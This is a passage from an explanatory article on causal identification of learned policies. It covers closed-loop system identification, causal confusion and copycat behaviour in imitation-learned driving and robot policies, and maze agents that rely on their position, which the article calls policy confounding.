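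The same rule applies to alarms. In the lever example, where the agent sets off the alarm in 45% of episodes, suppose the experimenter also sounds it in a random half of all episodes, after the agent has had its chance to press, but never silences it. Policy L reacts only to the wall, so the alarm's effect on its retreat rate should be 0. Comparing the randomly chosen half with the other half gives 0, whereas comparing all episodes with an alarm to all those without gives a difference of 0.56.

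For policy R, which reacts to every alarm, the coin flip raises the retreat rate from 0.45 to 1 and the alarm rate by the same amount, so the ratio is 1. For policy X, which retreats only when both the alarm and the wall are present, the ratio is 0.09, because in most episodes where X would retreat, the lever has already set off the alarm and the injection changes nothing. When a policy's response varies between situations, the ratio describes only those where the injection changed whether the alarm went off.

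The method also requires that the injected signal affect the action only through the observation under study. Choosing the signal by coin flip does not ensure this. Suppose the experimenter cools the room by opening a window, and the controller has a window sensor. If each unit of d also changes the heating by 0.2 through that sensor, the ratio becomes (0.2 − 0.5)/(1 + 2 × 0.2) = −0.21.

### A test in rabbits

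*Closed-Loop Identification of Baroreflex Properties in the Frequency Domain* (Kawada, Saku and Miyamoto, 2021) applied the ratio to the reflex that stabilizes blood pressure. When sensors in the arteries detect a rise in pressure, the nervous system reduces its signals to the heart and blood vessels, and the pressure falls. The nervous system's response is the controller, and the heart and vessels are the plant.

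This reflex allows an unusually good check on methods that leave the loop closed, because researchers can also open the loop surgically and compare the results. In anesthetized rabbits, they isolated the region containing the sensors and set its pressure with a pump. Setting the pressure this way is do(y) in Pearl's notation, so an ordinary regression of nerve activity on pressure gives the controller's response.

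Kawada and colleagues first applied the ordinary analysis to closed-loop recordings, estimating the controller from pressure to nerve activity and the plant from nerve activity to pressure. Both estimates use the same covariance between the two signals, so their time shifts at each frequency are equal and opposite. The true shifts need not be equal and opposite, and the two estimates could not both be right. They also show that if only the nervous system's own noise varies, the controller estimate is exactly the inverse of the plant, as in the thermostat's 1/G.

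They then infused and withdrew small amounts of blood on a random schedule that could switch every second. They divided the covariance between the schedule and nerve activity by the covariance between the schedule and pressure, which recovered the main features of the controller. The group had earlier compared closed-loop and open-loop results in the same animals and found no significant difference. That comparison left out the parameter that describes the response to fast changes, because switching once a second produced too little fast variation to estimate it.

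Once the researchers knew the controller, they could also estimate the plant without another injection. In the thermostat example, knowing K gives the controller's noise, w = u + Ky. This noise affects the room only through the heater, so it can serve as the instrument for G, which equals cov(y, w)/cov(u, w). The estimate is unreliable at frequencies where the controller has little noise of its own, as it was for slow changes in the rabbits.

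### Direct, indirect and joint approaches

Engineers divide methods of closed-loop identification into three groups, described here with the controller as the unknown.

The joint input-output approach treats the action and the observation as two outputs of one system and estimates how each responds to the injected signal. The ratio used for the thermostat and the rabbits is its simplest form. The analyst has to record the injected signal but does not need to know anything about the environment.

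The indirect approach measures only the action's response to the injected signal, −0.25 for the thermostat, and solves −K/(1 + GK) = −0.25 for K. With G = 2, this gives K = 0.5. But the analyst has to know G, and any error in G causes an error in K. Assuming G = 1, for example, would give K = 0.33.

The indirect approach is harder for nonlinear systems, which include nearly all trained networks. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) considers the usual engineering case of a known controller and an unknown plant. Measurement noise passes through the controller and back into the plant. In a linear system the analyst can treat this noise as if it were added at the end, but in a nonlinear system that is only an approximation for small noise. The approximation's accuracy depends on how sharply the system's response curves and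 how much the loop amplifies the noise, so a strong injected signal does not guarantee a good estimate.

The direct approach ignores the injected signal and fits a model to u and y as if there were no feedback. The failed regression of u on y is a crude example. More careful versions can succeed, and Enqvist notes in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* that they usually give more precise estimates than the other two approaches when the model is correct.

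### When identification works without injection

The outside world sometimes provides enough variation on its own. If the weather's variance in the thermostat example were 100 instead of 1, the plain regression would give −0.46, close to the true −0.5. The analyst can do better by recording the weather and using it as the instrument in place of d. For an agent in a simulator, the program's random draws can serve as the instrument if they are independent of the policy's randomness and affect the policy only through the observation in question.

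A delay in the controller helps too. Suppose the controller responds to the previous temperature reading, so that u(t) = −Ky(t−1) + w(t). The current noise, w(t), cannot have affected that earlier reading. If the noise is also unrelated from one period to the next, regressing u(t) on y(t−1) gives −K without any injection.

Persistent action noise biases this estimate. Suppose K is 0.25, so that the delayed loop settles down, and each period's action noise carries over 80% of the previous value, with the variances of w and v still 1. The regression then gives +0.07 instead of −0.25, because yesterday's noise warmed the room and is still present in today's action.

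An analyst who knows that the noise persists can correct for it by adding u(t−1) and y(t−2) to the regression. Together they account for the part of the noise that carried over, and the coefficient on y(t−1) returns to −0.25. Engineers call this using a correct noise model. The correction still needs some outside disturbance, because without v the previous temperature is a multiple of the previous action, and the regression cannot separate the two.

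Enqvist uses 10,000 samples from a simple plant under feedback to show how much the noise model matters. A model with the right structure for the plant but none for the noise gave a biased estimate, and adding the right noise structure made it accurate. In a similar exercise, Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) warns of a false peak that an ordinary frequency analysis produces. The peak has a narrow margin of error, so an analyst who did not already know the true system would see no sign in the output that the peak was false.

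In *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback*, Anderson and Gevers (1982) studied the case where nobody can inject a signal and the feedback is unknown, for example because a human operator provides it. They proved that recordings of u and y can determine both the plant and the controller if both are linear and unchanging and certain conditions on the delays and noise hold. If the outside disturbance also affects the action by another route, the method can still recover the plant but not the controller. This is a problem for studying an agent's policy, because an agent often has several ways to observe the same disturbance.

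*From closed-loop identification to dynamic networks* adds that the direct method also fails when the sensors are noisy. The ratio still works as long as the noise is unrelated to the injected signal.

Some loops produce too little variation for any of these methods. Gustavsson and colleagues describe a plant with two unknown parameters, a and b, and a noise-free controller that always sets u = gy. The next output then depends on a and b only through bg − a, so infinitely many pairs of a and b fit equally well, even if g is known. The data lack overlap because the same observation always comes with the same action. Switching between two values of g solves this by giving two equations for the two unknowns.

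### The cost of disturbing a working system

Opening the loop is often impossible. A person who stopped correcting their balance would fall over, and a factory may be unsafe or unprofitable with its controllers switched off. Injecting a signal leaves the controller running. *A numerical investigation of direct and indirect closed-loop architectures for estimating nonminimum-phase zeros* (Sobolic, Aljanaideh and Bernstein, 2018) notes that the added signal improves the estimate but disrupts the system's performance.

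With the right analysis, the experimenter can disturb the system less. In the thermostat example, injecting a disturbance with variance 1 raises the variance of the room's temperature only from 1.25 to 1.5. Plain regression would need a disturbance with variance 75 to get as close as −0.45, and that would raise the temperature's variance to 20.

A gentler injection requires more data. With n independent periods, the ratio's standard error is about

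(1 + GK) × sd(w) / (sd(d) × √n),

where sd is the standard deviation. For the thermostat this is 2/√n, or 0.1 after 400 periods. If the injected changes were a tenth as large, the same precision would take 40,000 periods.

A controller that works well also cancels most of what the experimenter injects. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, show that estimates of the plant are poor at the frequencies where control is good. They also note that a ratio can have infinite variance because noise may bring its denominator close to zero. Taking the geometric mean of the ratios from two or more experiments generally solves this problem, but taking the arithmetic mean does not.

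To study human balance, Hwang, Agada and colleagues applied four independent disturbances at once, two mechanical and two sensory, to people standing on a normal or a short surface (*Identification of the Unstable Human Postural Control System*, 2016). A push affects the commands sent to the muscles only through what the person senses, so researchers can use it to identify the nervous system's response. They can use a false sensory signal to identify the body's mechanics, because the signal moves the body only through the muscles.

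## The driving model that brakes because its brake light is on

Recordings can mislead the algorithm that trains an agent, as well as the people who study one. In imitation learning, an algorithm fits a policy to recordings of an expert performing a task. The simplest version, behavioral cloning, trains a neural network to predict the expert's action from the expert's observations. The network never acts during training, so it can only learn the associations in the recordings, some of which result from the expert's own earlier actions.

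*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windshield and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The network with the visible dashboard has learned to brake when the light is on. The driver brakes because a pedestrian is in the road, and braking turns on the light. Causal confusion is the failure that results when a policy learns to treat an observation like this as the cause of the expert's actions.

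### What happens when the model drives

As a made-up example, suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, with five stops of 40 frames each. In each frame, the brake light shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of each stop, when the light is still off, and in the first frame after each stop, when the light is still on. That makes 10 errors, or 99% accuracy. A policy that watches for pedestrians but makes a random mistake in 2% of frames scores only 98%.

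Once the model drives, its own braking controls the light. The car sets off with the light off, so the model doesn't brake and the light stays off, even if a pedestrian steps out. If something did switch the light on, the model would brake, which would keep the light on, and the car would never move again. A network that gives some weight to both the light and the pedestrian may do better but brake late.

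The ten frames where the driver's action changes are evidence against relying on the brake light. A higher frame rate makes them a smaller share of the recording. At twice the rate, the same drive has 2,000 frames and still only ten errors, so the rule's accuracy rises to 99.5%. Testing the model on recordings held back from training doesn't reveal the problem, because the expert was driving in those too.

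### Better predictions and worse performance

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in five tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward. In both, the previous action was one more number in the observations. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, it was a small symbol on the screen. The comparison policies had the same network design and learned from the same demonstrations, but saw random noise instead of the extra number, or a screen without the symbol.

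The policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the policies that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy that saw the symbol predicted held-out expert actions better than the policy that didn't, but it played worse. In an earlier version of the paper by de Haan and colleagues, the policy scored 15.0 without the symbol and −4.0 with it, on a scale from −21 to 21.

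The researchers planted the misleading cue in these tasks. For a more natural case, they reproduced a result from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). In that paper, policies learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V using the view from the car and an overhead map of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Some versions of the map also showed the car's own recent path.

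| Driving policy | Prediction error on held-out recordings ("perplexity") | Average distance between takeovers | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without its recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| With its recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |

A takeover here means the game's own driver stepped in because the car had been still for 30 seconds. The collision counts varied widely between runs, but the pattern was the same when Wang and colleagues drew the map with north at the top instead of the direction of travel. Adding the path lowered the prediction error from 0.969 to 0.853 and the distance from 235.85 to 96.70.

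So accuracy on recorded data can rise because a policy has learned the wrong cue. An engineer who chose between these policies by prediction error would pick the worse driver. But the table doesn't establish that the policy continued its recent path instead of responding to the road. Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting to the expert's data, and nobody changed the path shown to the trained policy to see how its driving responded.

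### Two ways to search for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that starts with one network able to act as many different policies. If the observation X consists of n separate variables, a mask G is a list of n ones and zeros that says which variables the policy may use. The policy for a given mask is

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where f is the network and ⊙ multiplies each variable by its entry in the mask, so a zero hides it. The network also receives the mask itself, which tells it what is hidden. Training draws a new mask at random each time, so the network learns to predict the expert's action from any subset of the variables.

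With 30 variables, there are more than a billion masks. Scoring them on the recordings would again favor those that include the misleading cue, so the researchers get new information by intervening in one of two ways.

The expert-query method runs a mixture of the candidate policies, picks out the resulting situations where the candidates disagree most about what to do, and has the expert choose an action in each. For example, a candidate that relies on the brake light will reach a pedestrian with the light still off. The expert says to brake, which counts against every mask that makes the policy depend on the light.

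Policy execution doesn't require the expert. The researchers pick a mask, run the policy with that mask for one episode, and record the total reward. Then they fit a linear regression of reward on the mask's entries, which estimates how much each variable helps or hurts. They draw the next mask from a distribution that favors helpful variables, and repeat. The regression keeps the search manageable because it estimates one weight per variable instead of a score for every mask. The expert-query method uses the same kind of regression, but scores masks by their agreement with the expert's answers.

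Policy execution nearly closed the performance gap in MountainCar and Hopper after tens of episodes, and the resulting masks kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. For the Atari games, the researchers first had to compress each image into a few dozen variables, which lowered the scores even without the misleading symbol. The earlier version of the paper gives these results:

| Atari score with compressed images | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
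|---|---|---|---|
| Previous action not shown | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Previous action shown | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Previous action shown, after policy execution | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |

The search recovered nearly all of the loss in Pong, about half in Enduro, and more than all of it in UpNDown.

Querying the expert also identified the right variables in MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert what to do in situations the learner reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to achieve similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Expert queries were ineffective in the Atari games. The researchers think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well.

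Both methods need variables that separate the causes from the misleading cue. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three variables so that each contained part of the previous action, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

The two methods can also identify different variables. Policy execution finds the variables that help a policy earn reward, which may not be the ones the expert used. If an expert driver taps the wheel whenever a song ends, and the tapping doesn't affect the reward, policy execution can't reveal that the song mattered, but expert queries could.

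In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) intervene on the state in which the system starts and use the results to decide which variables to mask. Their method uses neither rewards nor queries. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never masks a variable that influences the expert, and they demonstrate it on two simple control tasks.

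### Setting the light by hand

De Haan and colleagues also describe a more direct experiment, which is to set the brake light on or off and watch what the expert does. If a coin flip controls the light instead of the pedal, it breaks the light's link with earlier braking, as it did for the alarm and the lever. An expert who watches the road then brakes equally often either way:

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake | do(light off)).

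This test identifies the expert's cue, but not what a network learned from the expert's recordings. To find that out, the experimenter has to run the same test while the network is driving, or edit the light in the network's input.

| Situation | Expert | Model that relies on the light |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road, light off (common in recordings) | Drives on | Drives on |
| Pedestrian, light on (common in recordings) | Brakes | Brakes |
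| Clear road, light forced on | Drives on | Brakes |
| Pedestrian, light forced off | Brakes | Drives on |

The expert and the model behave differently only in situations the experimenter creates. Comparing the two experiments shows whether the model learned the expert's rule. If an expert used the light, for instance to check that the brakes worked, a model that also used it would be a faithful copy.

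A model unaffected by the brake light could still be causally confused. Braking also lowers the speedometer reading and slows the movement of the scene between frames. The model could rely on either of these cues, much as some maze agents rely on their position instead of remembering a signal.

### Policies that copy their previous action

Masking the dashboard doesn't help if the network can work out the previous action from other observations. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily recover past actions from its observations, often from just two successive video frames. In their example, a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action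 predicts every action correctly except the switch from waiting to driving, and on the road it never sets off.

Other researchers had noticed the same behavior. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists "inertia" and "causal confusion" as other names for it, and cites six earlier reports in which policies given past observations did worse than policies given only the present one. According to *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), a copycat driver usually brakes late or not at all when a pedestrian is ahead.

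Wen and colleagues looked for copying by training a small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine actions alone. In all six simulated robot tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In Hopper, for example, the network's squared error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. The more predictable an imitator was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn.

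This measure uses only on-policy rollouts, so it can't show what the imitator reacts to. Some of the simulated cheetahs never started moving. A motionless cheetah's actions are easy to predict whether it is copying its last action or responding correctly to a scene that never changes. Changing the earlier frames while keeping the present one fixed would be a more direct test.

To fix this, they train a second network, the adversary, to recover the previous action from the policy's internal summary of its observations, while training the policy to produce a summary that prevents this. Removing all information about the previous action would make the policy worse, because the previous action often resembles the right next one. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so the policy only has to remove information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already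 provide. This improved performance on a variety of tasks without any new interaction with the environment.

### Driving models since 2023

The 2019 experiments used small networks and deliberately added cues. Larger driving models receive the car's own speed and acceleration as inputs, which engineers call ego status. These inputs carry much the same information as a brake light.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) changed the inputs to a trained driving model called VAD. When they replaced all camera images with blank ones, its planned path stayed largely the same, but when they changed the speed input, the plan changed greatly. The test recordings came from nuScenes, a collection of real drives. Because 73.9% of the data is straight driving, keeping the same speed and direction usually matched the human driver.

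Newer benchmarks leave out many such easy scenes, but *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) found that one of them, NAVSIM, still rewards a similar shortcut. In NAVSIM, a model plans four seconds of driving from one recorded moment. The researchers replaced a driving model's cameras with stored impressions of earlier drives through the same place, which show the road but not the current traffic. This version scored 91.1 out of 100, against 93.7 with cameras. It even stopped at red lights it could not see. In most of the cases the researchers examined, the recorded ego status showed that the human driver had already begun to brake.

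The advantage shrank once the model had to produce its own ego status. RealEngine, a simulator, can test models on NAVSIM scenes with or without letting their actions affect what they observe next. Without that feedback, the version without cameras scored 87.1 and the version with cameras 86.6. With feedback, they scored 72.3 and 88.2. On Bench2Drive, where every route starts from a standstill and runs much longer, the version without cameras completed 9.5% of the routes and the version with cameras 30.5%. These results show that a model can score well on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic, but not that models with cameras ignore it.

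In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a trained model more directly by giving Alpamayo-1.5, a recent driving model, pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the lane. When the obstacle was there, 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into it. Yet a simple classifier could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal representation of the images.

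Removing the model's record of its own motion changed its planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. This comparison alone is weak evidence of a shortcut. A car's speed largely determines how far it travels in the next few seconds, so even a careful driver's plan would change greatly if the driver didn't know the speed.

The results with other cars are more convincing evidence that the model reacts to obstacles, though too weakly. In 24 simulated scenes, the car ahead stopped and the model had to brake to avoid it. The model slowed by about 2 meters per second compared with scenes where the other car kept moving, but still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24. Cercola and colleagues point out that human drivers rarely have to brake hard for a stationary obstacle, so ordinary recordings contain few examples.

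The model could brake when the researchers corrected its plans. Their correction steered each plan away from the obstacle as the model generated it, without changing the model's weights. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans that ran into it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and collisions fell from 13 to zero. When they instead estimated the position from the model's own representation, the share at new locations fell from 65.0% to 11.7%.

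Another approach is to change the model's design. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a planner with one branch that plans from the scene without ego status and another that plans mainly from the car's motion. The paper reports that this planner relies much less on the shortcut. The problem is still common enough that *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists copying the expert's previous action and relying on ego status among the reasons learned planners fail.

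### Robots with a memory

Many robot builders avoid the copycat problem by giving their policies almost no history. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that, because of causal confusion, the vast majority of imitation-learning policies receive only the current observation and at most one or two earlier frames. A robot with so little history can't keep track of which drawers it has already searched.

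Researchers disagree about how serious the problem still is. Many current robots use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a sequence of actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the predictability test on these policies. Older regression policies were more predictable from their past actions than the expert was, but diffusion policies were much less predictable than the expert, which is the opposite of copying. Training diffusion policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones roughly tripled their success rate.

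In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) still found policies that relied on misleading patterns in their history. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, policies that saw only the present succeeded 14.4% of the time on average, and adding the history lowered this to 12.8%. In a task of moving marshmallows, the robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

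They also found a newer case in which better predictions came with worse performance. They trained a policy to enter a seven-digit password with a simulated robot, and added a training objective that rewarded it for tracking how many buttons it had pressed. Tracking improved on new expert recordings, but in the policy's own rollouts, tracking accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They attribute this to a lack of recordings of the expert correcting mistakes, so the policy's own errors soon produce histories unlike any in training.

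Predicting a longer stretch of actions at once reduced the problem, and the made-up driving example suggests why. Repeating the previous action gives the wrong next action in 10 of the 1,000 frames. If the policy must predict the next 20 actions, repetition gets part of the answer wrong in 200 frames, so training penalizes copying far more often. Another remedy used a separate vision-language model to pick out a few important moments, such as when a drawer opened, and showed the policy only those moments from the past. The average success rate on the real robot was 53.6% with this remedy, compared with 31.8% for the method of Torne and colleagues.

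More data may also be enough. For *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), Agarwal, Wei and colleagues trained nearly 200 policies and found that long histories did little harm with enough demonstrations and a suitable network design. When policies with long histories failed, it was mostly because they handled objects badly. Those that completed the movements usually remembered what they needed to. The researchers note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies.

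Removing a suspect input can help a great deal or cause a new failure. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that robots generalized better without direct readings of their own joints and position. Removing these readings raised average success from 0% to 85% when the researchers changed the height of the setup, and from 6% to 64% when they shifted it sideways. These robots had wide-angle wrist cameras that showed everything the task required. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a policy without such readings matched recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full policy. But it succeeded in only 18.2% of trials on one set of object-handling tasks and 2.0% on a set of longer ones, so its accuracy on the recordings had wrongly suggested that the readings were unnecessary.

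## Maze agents that read their position instead of remembering a signal

The brake light misled a driving model because an expert's braking had switched it on. An agent that learns by trial and error can create a misleading cue for itself. One simple setting where this happens is a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left and a right branch. A signal at the start indicates which branch holds the reward, but the agent can no longer see the signal when it has to choose, so the task seems to test memory.

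An agent can succeed without any memory if the corridor is wide enough to have two sides. When the signal means left, the agent steps to the left wall and follows it to the left branch. It needs the signal only for the first step, because after that it can use its position to choose the branch.

Choosing the signal at random can't show whether the agent remembers the signal or reads its own position, just as it couldn't for the robot that walked to the left wall when an alarm sounded. The experimenter has to move the agent partway through the run without changing the signal.

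### A push to the opposite wall

Déletang and colleagues ran this test in a small simulated maze. The floor tile at the start is grass if the reward is on the left and sand if it is on the right. The agent sees only one tile in each direction, so it loses sight of this signal as it walks.

The researchers trained two agents, one with a memory layer that carries information from each step to the next and one without. The agent without the layer acts only on what it sees at that moment. A few steps into the corridor, the researchers used a coin flip to decide whether to push the agent to the opposite wall. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 rollouts for each case.

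| Share of rollouts | Agent with memory | Agent without memory |
|---|---|---|
| On the matching side of the corridor, grass signal | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| On the matching side of the corridor, sand signal | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| Correct branch, grass signal, no push | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Correct branch, sand signal, no push | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Correct branch, grass signal, after the push | 99.6% | 10.7% |
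| Correct branch, sand signal, after the push | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Without the push, both agents walk along the matching wall and find the reward, so an observer can't tell that one of them uses memory. After the push, the agent with memory crosses back and takes the correct branch, while the other follows its new wall to the wrong one.

When the floor signal is grass and nothing pushes the agents, both take the left branch at the end with probability close to 1. When a push puts them on the right side of the corridor with the same floor signal, that probability is 0.996 for one agent and 0.107 for the other.

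The estimates start from the assumption that all probabilities are equally likely, so they never reach 0 or 1. For example, 250 successes in 250 rollouts would give 251/252, or 0.996, and no successes would give 0.004. The agent with memory may therefore never have failed after a push, and the other agent may never have recovered from a push after the sand signal.

The researchers knew beforehand that one agent had no memory, so its failure after the push validates the test. The other agent's success is more informative about the agent itself, because a network with a memory layer doesn't have to use it to remember the signal. This agent could have followed the wall too.

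The agent's lack of memory also lets us check whether pushing it to a wall is equivalent to letting it walk there. An agent without memory can't distinguish the two. After the grass signal and a push to the right, it should therefore take the left branch about as often as in undisturbed runs with the sand signal, which is 2.3% of the time. It actually did so 10.7% of the time. Déletang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the push may sometimes have left the agent in a spot it rarely reaches by itself. For the opposite push, the expected figure is 1.0% and the actual one was 0.4%.

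### What a wrong turn after a push proves

A wrong turn shows that the agent's choice depends on something the push changed, and that any memory of the signal was too weak to correct it. It doesn't show which change matters, because the push alters the nearest wall, the tiles in view and the distance to each branch all at once. An experimenter would have to change these one at a time to find out, for instance by editing the view without moving the agent.

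A push could also confuse an agent that does remember the signal, if nothing similar happened in training. The failure rate helps distinguish the two explanations. A confused agent that picks a branch at random would be right half the time. The agent without memory was right far less often, so it was following its new position rather than guessing.

Success after a push is ambiguous too. An agent might forget the signal but remember that its first step was to the left. That memory survives the push, so the agent recovers as if it remembered the signal. Forcing the first step to the wrong side would distinguish the two kinds of memory. The table gives idealized success rates for four hypothetical agents, assuming that an agent remembers the step it actually took.

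| What the agent relies on at the junction | No disturbance | Pushed to the other wall | First step forced to the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the signal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Memory of its first step | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Its position | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Memory of the signal, but any disturbance makes it guess | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A useful control is to push the agent across the corridor and immediately back. An agent that reads its position would then succeed, while one confused by any disturbance would still fail half the time.

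An agent that fails the push test did use the signal to choose a wall. The signal still determines where the agent ends up, but only through the agent's position.

### When the designer creates the correlation

Déletang and colleagues also studied a T-maze in which the agent's behavior doesn't affect the misleading cue. The reward is a pill at the end of one branch, and the floor is either grass or sand. The designer built some of the mazes so that each type of floor always goes with the same pill location. One agent trained only in these mazes, and another trained in mazes with all four combinations of floor and pill location.

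When floor and pill matched as usual, both agents found the pill in about 99% of runs or more. When the researchers moved the pill at random, independently of the floor, the agent with varied training still found it 99.6% of the time, but the other agent's success fell to 53.6% for pills on the left and 47.3% for pills on the right. The other agent was following the floor: when the researchers set the floor instead, it predicted that agent's choice in 99.6% and 98.7% of runs, while the choices of the agent with varied training split about evenly.

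The correlation between floor and pill is easier to break than the one between signal and wall. If the designer rearranges the maze before the run starts, floor and pill stay separate until the end. No arrangement of the starting tile can keep signal and wall separate, because the agent restores the link with its first step in every run. The wall test therefore needs an intervention during the run.

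### Policy confounding

The agent without memory had to use its position. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that agents can come to rely on their position even when they have access to the signal, and calls the cause policy confounding. As an agent settles on one way of doing a task, its own routine makes some observations redundant, and its network may learn to ignore them.

To define this, let s be the full state, meaning everything the agent has observed that could matter. A state representation Φ(s) keeps only part of it, such as the agent's current location. A policy π confounds the representation if, for some states and some action a,

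R^π(Φ(s_t), a_t) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s_t)), a_t)

or

Pr^π(Φ(s_{t+1}) | Φ(s_t), a_t) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(s_{t+1}) | do(Φ(s_t)), a_t).

R is the reward, and t and t+1 are successive time steps. The left side of each line covers only the states the policy visits. On the right, someone sets Φ(s) from outside, and the rest of the state can take any value compatible with it. The lines mean that the partial information predicts the reward or the next step correctly along the policy's usual paths, but not everywhere.

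A trained agent that arrives at the green end of a maze always earns +1, because it only goes there after a green signal. If someone places an agent at the green end regardless of the signal, the reward may be +1 or −1, so the agent's location is no longer enough to predict it.

Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a policy lets an agent rely on fewer variables than the task generally requires, the policy confounds the resulting representation. A confounded representation can also include variables irrelevant to the task. For example, if an agent always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, the time determines its location, so it could choose every action from the time alone.

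This doesn't contradict Schulte and Poupart, whose equation is about setting the action from outside. Policy confounding appears when someone sets the situation instead.

The definition describes a shortcut that works along the policy's usual paths, but a trained agent may not use it. To test whether agents do, Suau and colleagues trained them in three small mazes and then forced them off those paths.

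### Ice, a missing key and a detour

In Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and earns +1 for reaching the maze end of the same color and −1 for reaching the other. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so the agent learns to take a shortest path. At every step, its input includes its location and a stack of its past observations, so it can look up the signal later. In the test version, a patch of ice in the middle of the maze makes the agent slip from the upper lane to the lower one, or the reverse.

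In Key2Door, the agent collects a key near one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other end. Its current observation doesn't show whether it has the key, but its past locations do. In training it always starts near the key, so it already has the key whenever it approaches the door. In the test version it starts next to the door without the key.

Diversion involves no memory. The agent sees its column and row, but its usual path stays in the top row, so it can choose its actions from the column alone. In the test version, a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row, where the same column requires a different action.

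| Maze | What the task requires | What is enough on the usual path | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The signal and the location | The location | Ice moves the agent to the other lane |
| Key2Door | Whether it has the key, and the location | The location | The agent starts beside the door without the key |
| Diversion | The column and the row | The column | A sign forces the agent into the other row |

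An agent could reach all of these situations in the original mazes by taking a different route. The test versions only ensure that it reaches them. Suau and colleagues call the ability to handle such situations "out-of-trajectory generalization." Their example is a robot that fetches coffee by one route and makes copies in a printer room. When the coffee route is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with a copy instead of coffee. The robot has been in the printer room before, so this failure differs from one caused by new conditions, such as a wet floor.

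The researchers compared two standard training methods, PPO and DQN, with ten random seeds each. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from the current policy's recent runs. DQN stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of it, so it also trains on the behavior of earlier versions of the policy.

In all three mazes, PPO agents at first improved in both the training and the test versions. Then they settled on a route, and their test scores fell while their training scores stayed high. DQN agents performed optimally in both versions long after they had settled on a route, so the test version must still have been solvable.

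The two methods differ in more than their data, so comparing them doesn't by itself show that the older experience made the difference. A second experiment, which varied the size of DQN's buffer, gives better evidence. DQN did well in Frozen T-Maze with a buffer of 100,000 experiences, but with a buffer of 10,000 it began to fail on the ice. The small buffer soon held only runs from recent, nearly identical policies. Results were similar in the other two mazes. A large buffer helps because it also contains runs in which the agent saw the green signal and wandered into the purple lane, and in those runs location alone predicts the wrong reward.

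The agent's lower score on the ice doesn't explain why it went wrong, so Suau and colleagues also tested the network directly. They gave the PPO policy the same stack of past observations twice, changing only the color of the signal, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, changing the color had a strong effect near the end of the maze. After 30,000 steps the effect there was weaker, and by 100,000 steps the color mattered only at the start. The agent had learned to use the signal at the junction and then stopped using it, so an analyst who tested it only early in training would have concluded that it relied on the signal there.

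The ice and the edited input together make a strong case. The ice shows that the agent fails in a real run, and the edit shows that the signal no longer influences its choice there. Either result alone would be weaker evidence, because ice might confuse an agent for other reasons and an edited input can contain combinations the agent rarely meets.

### Why random noise is not enough

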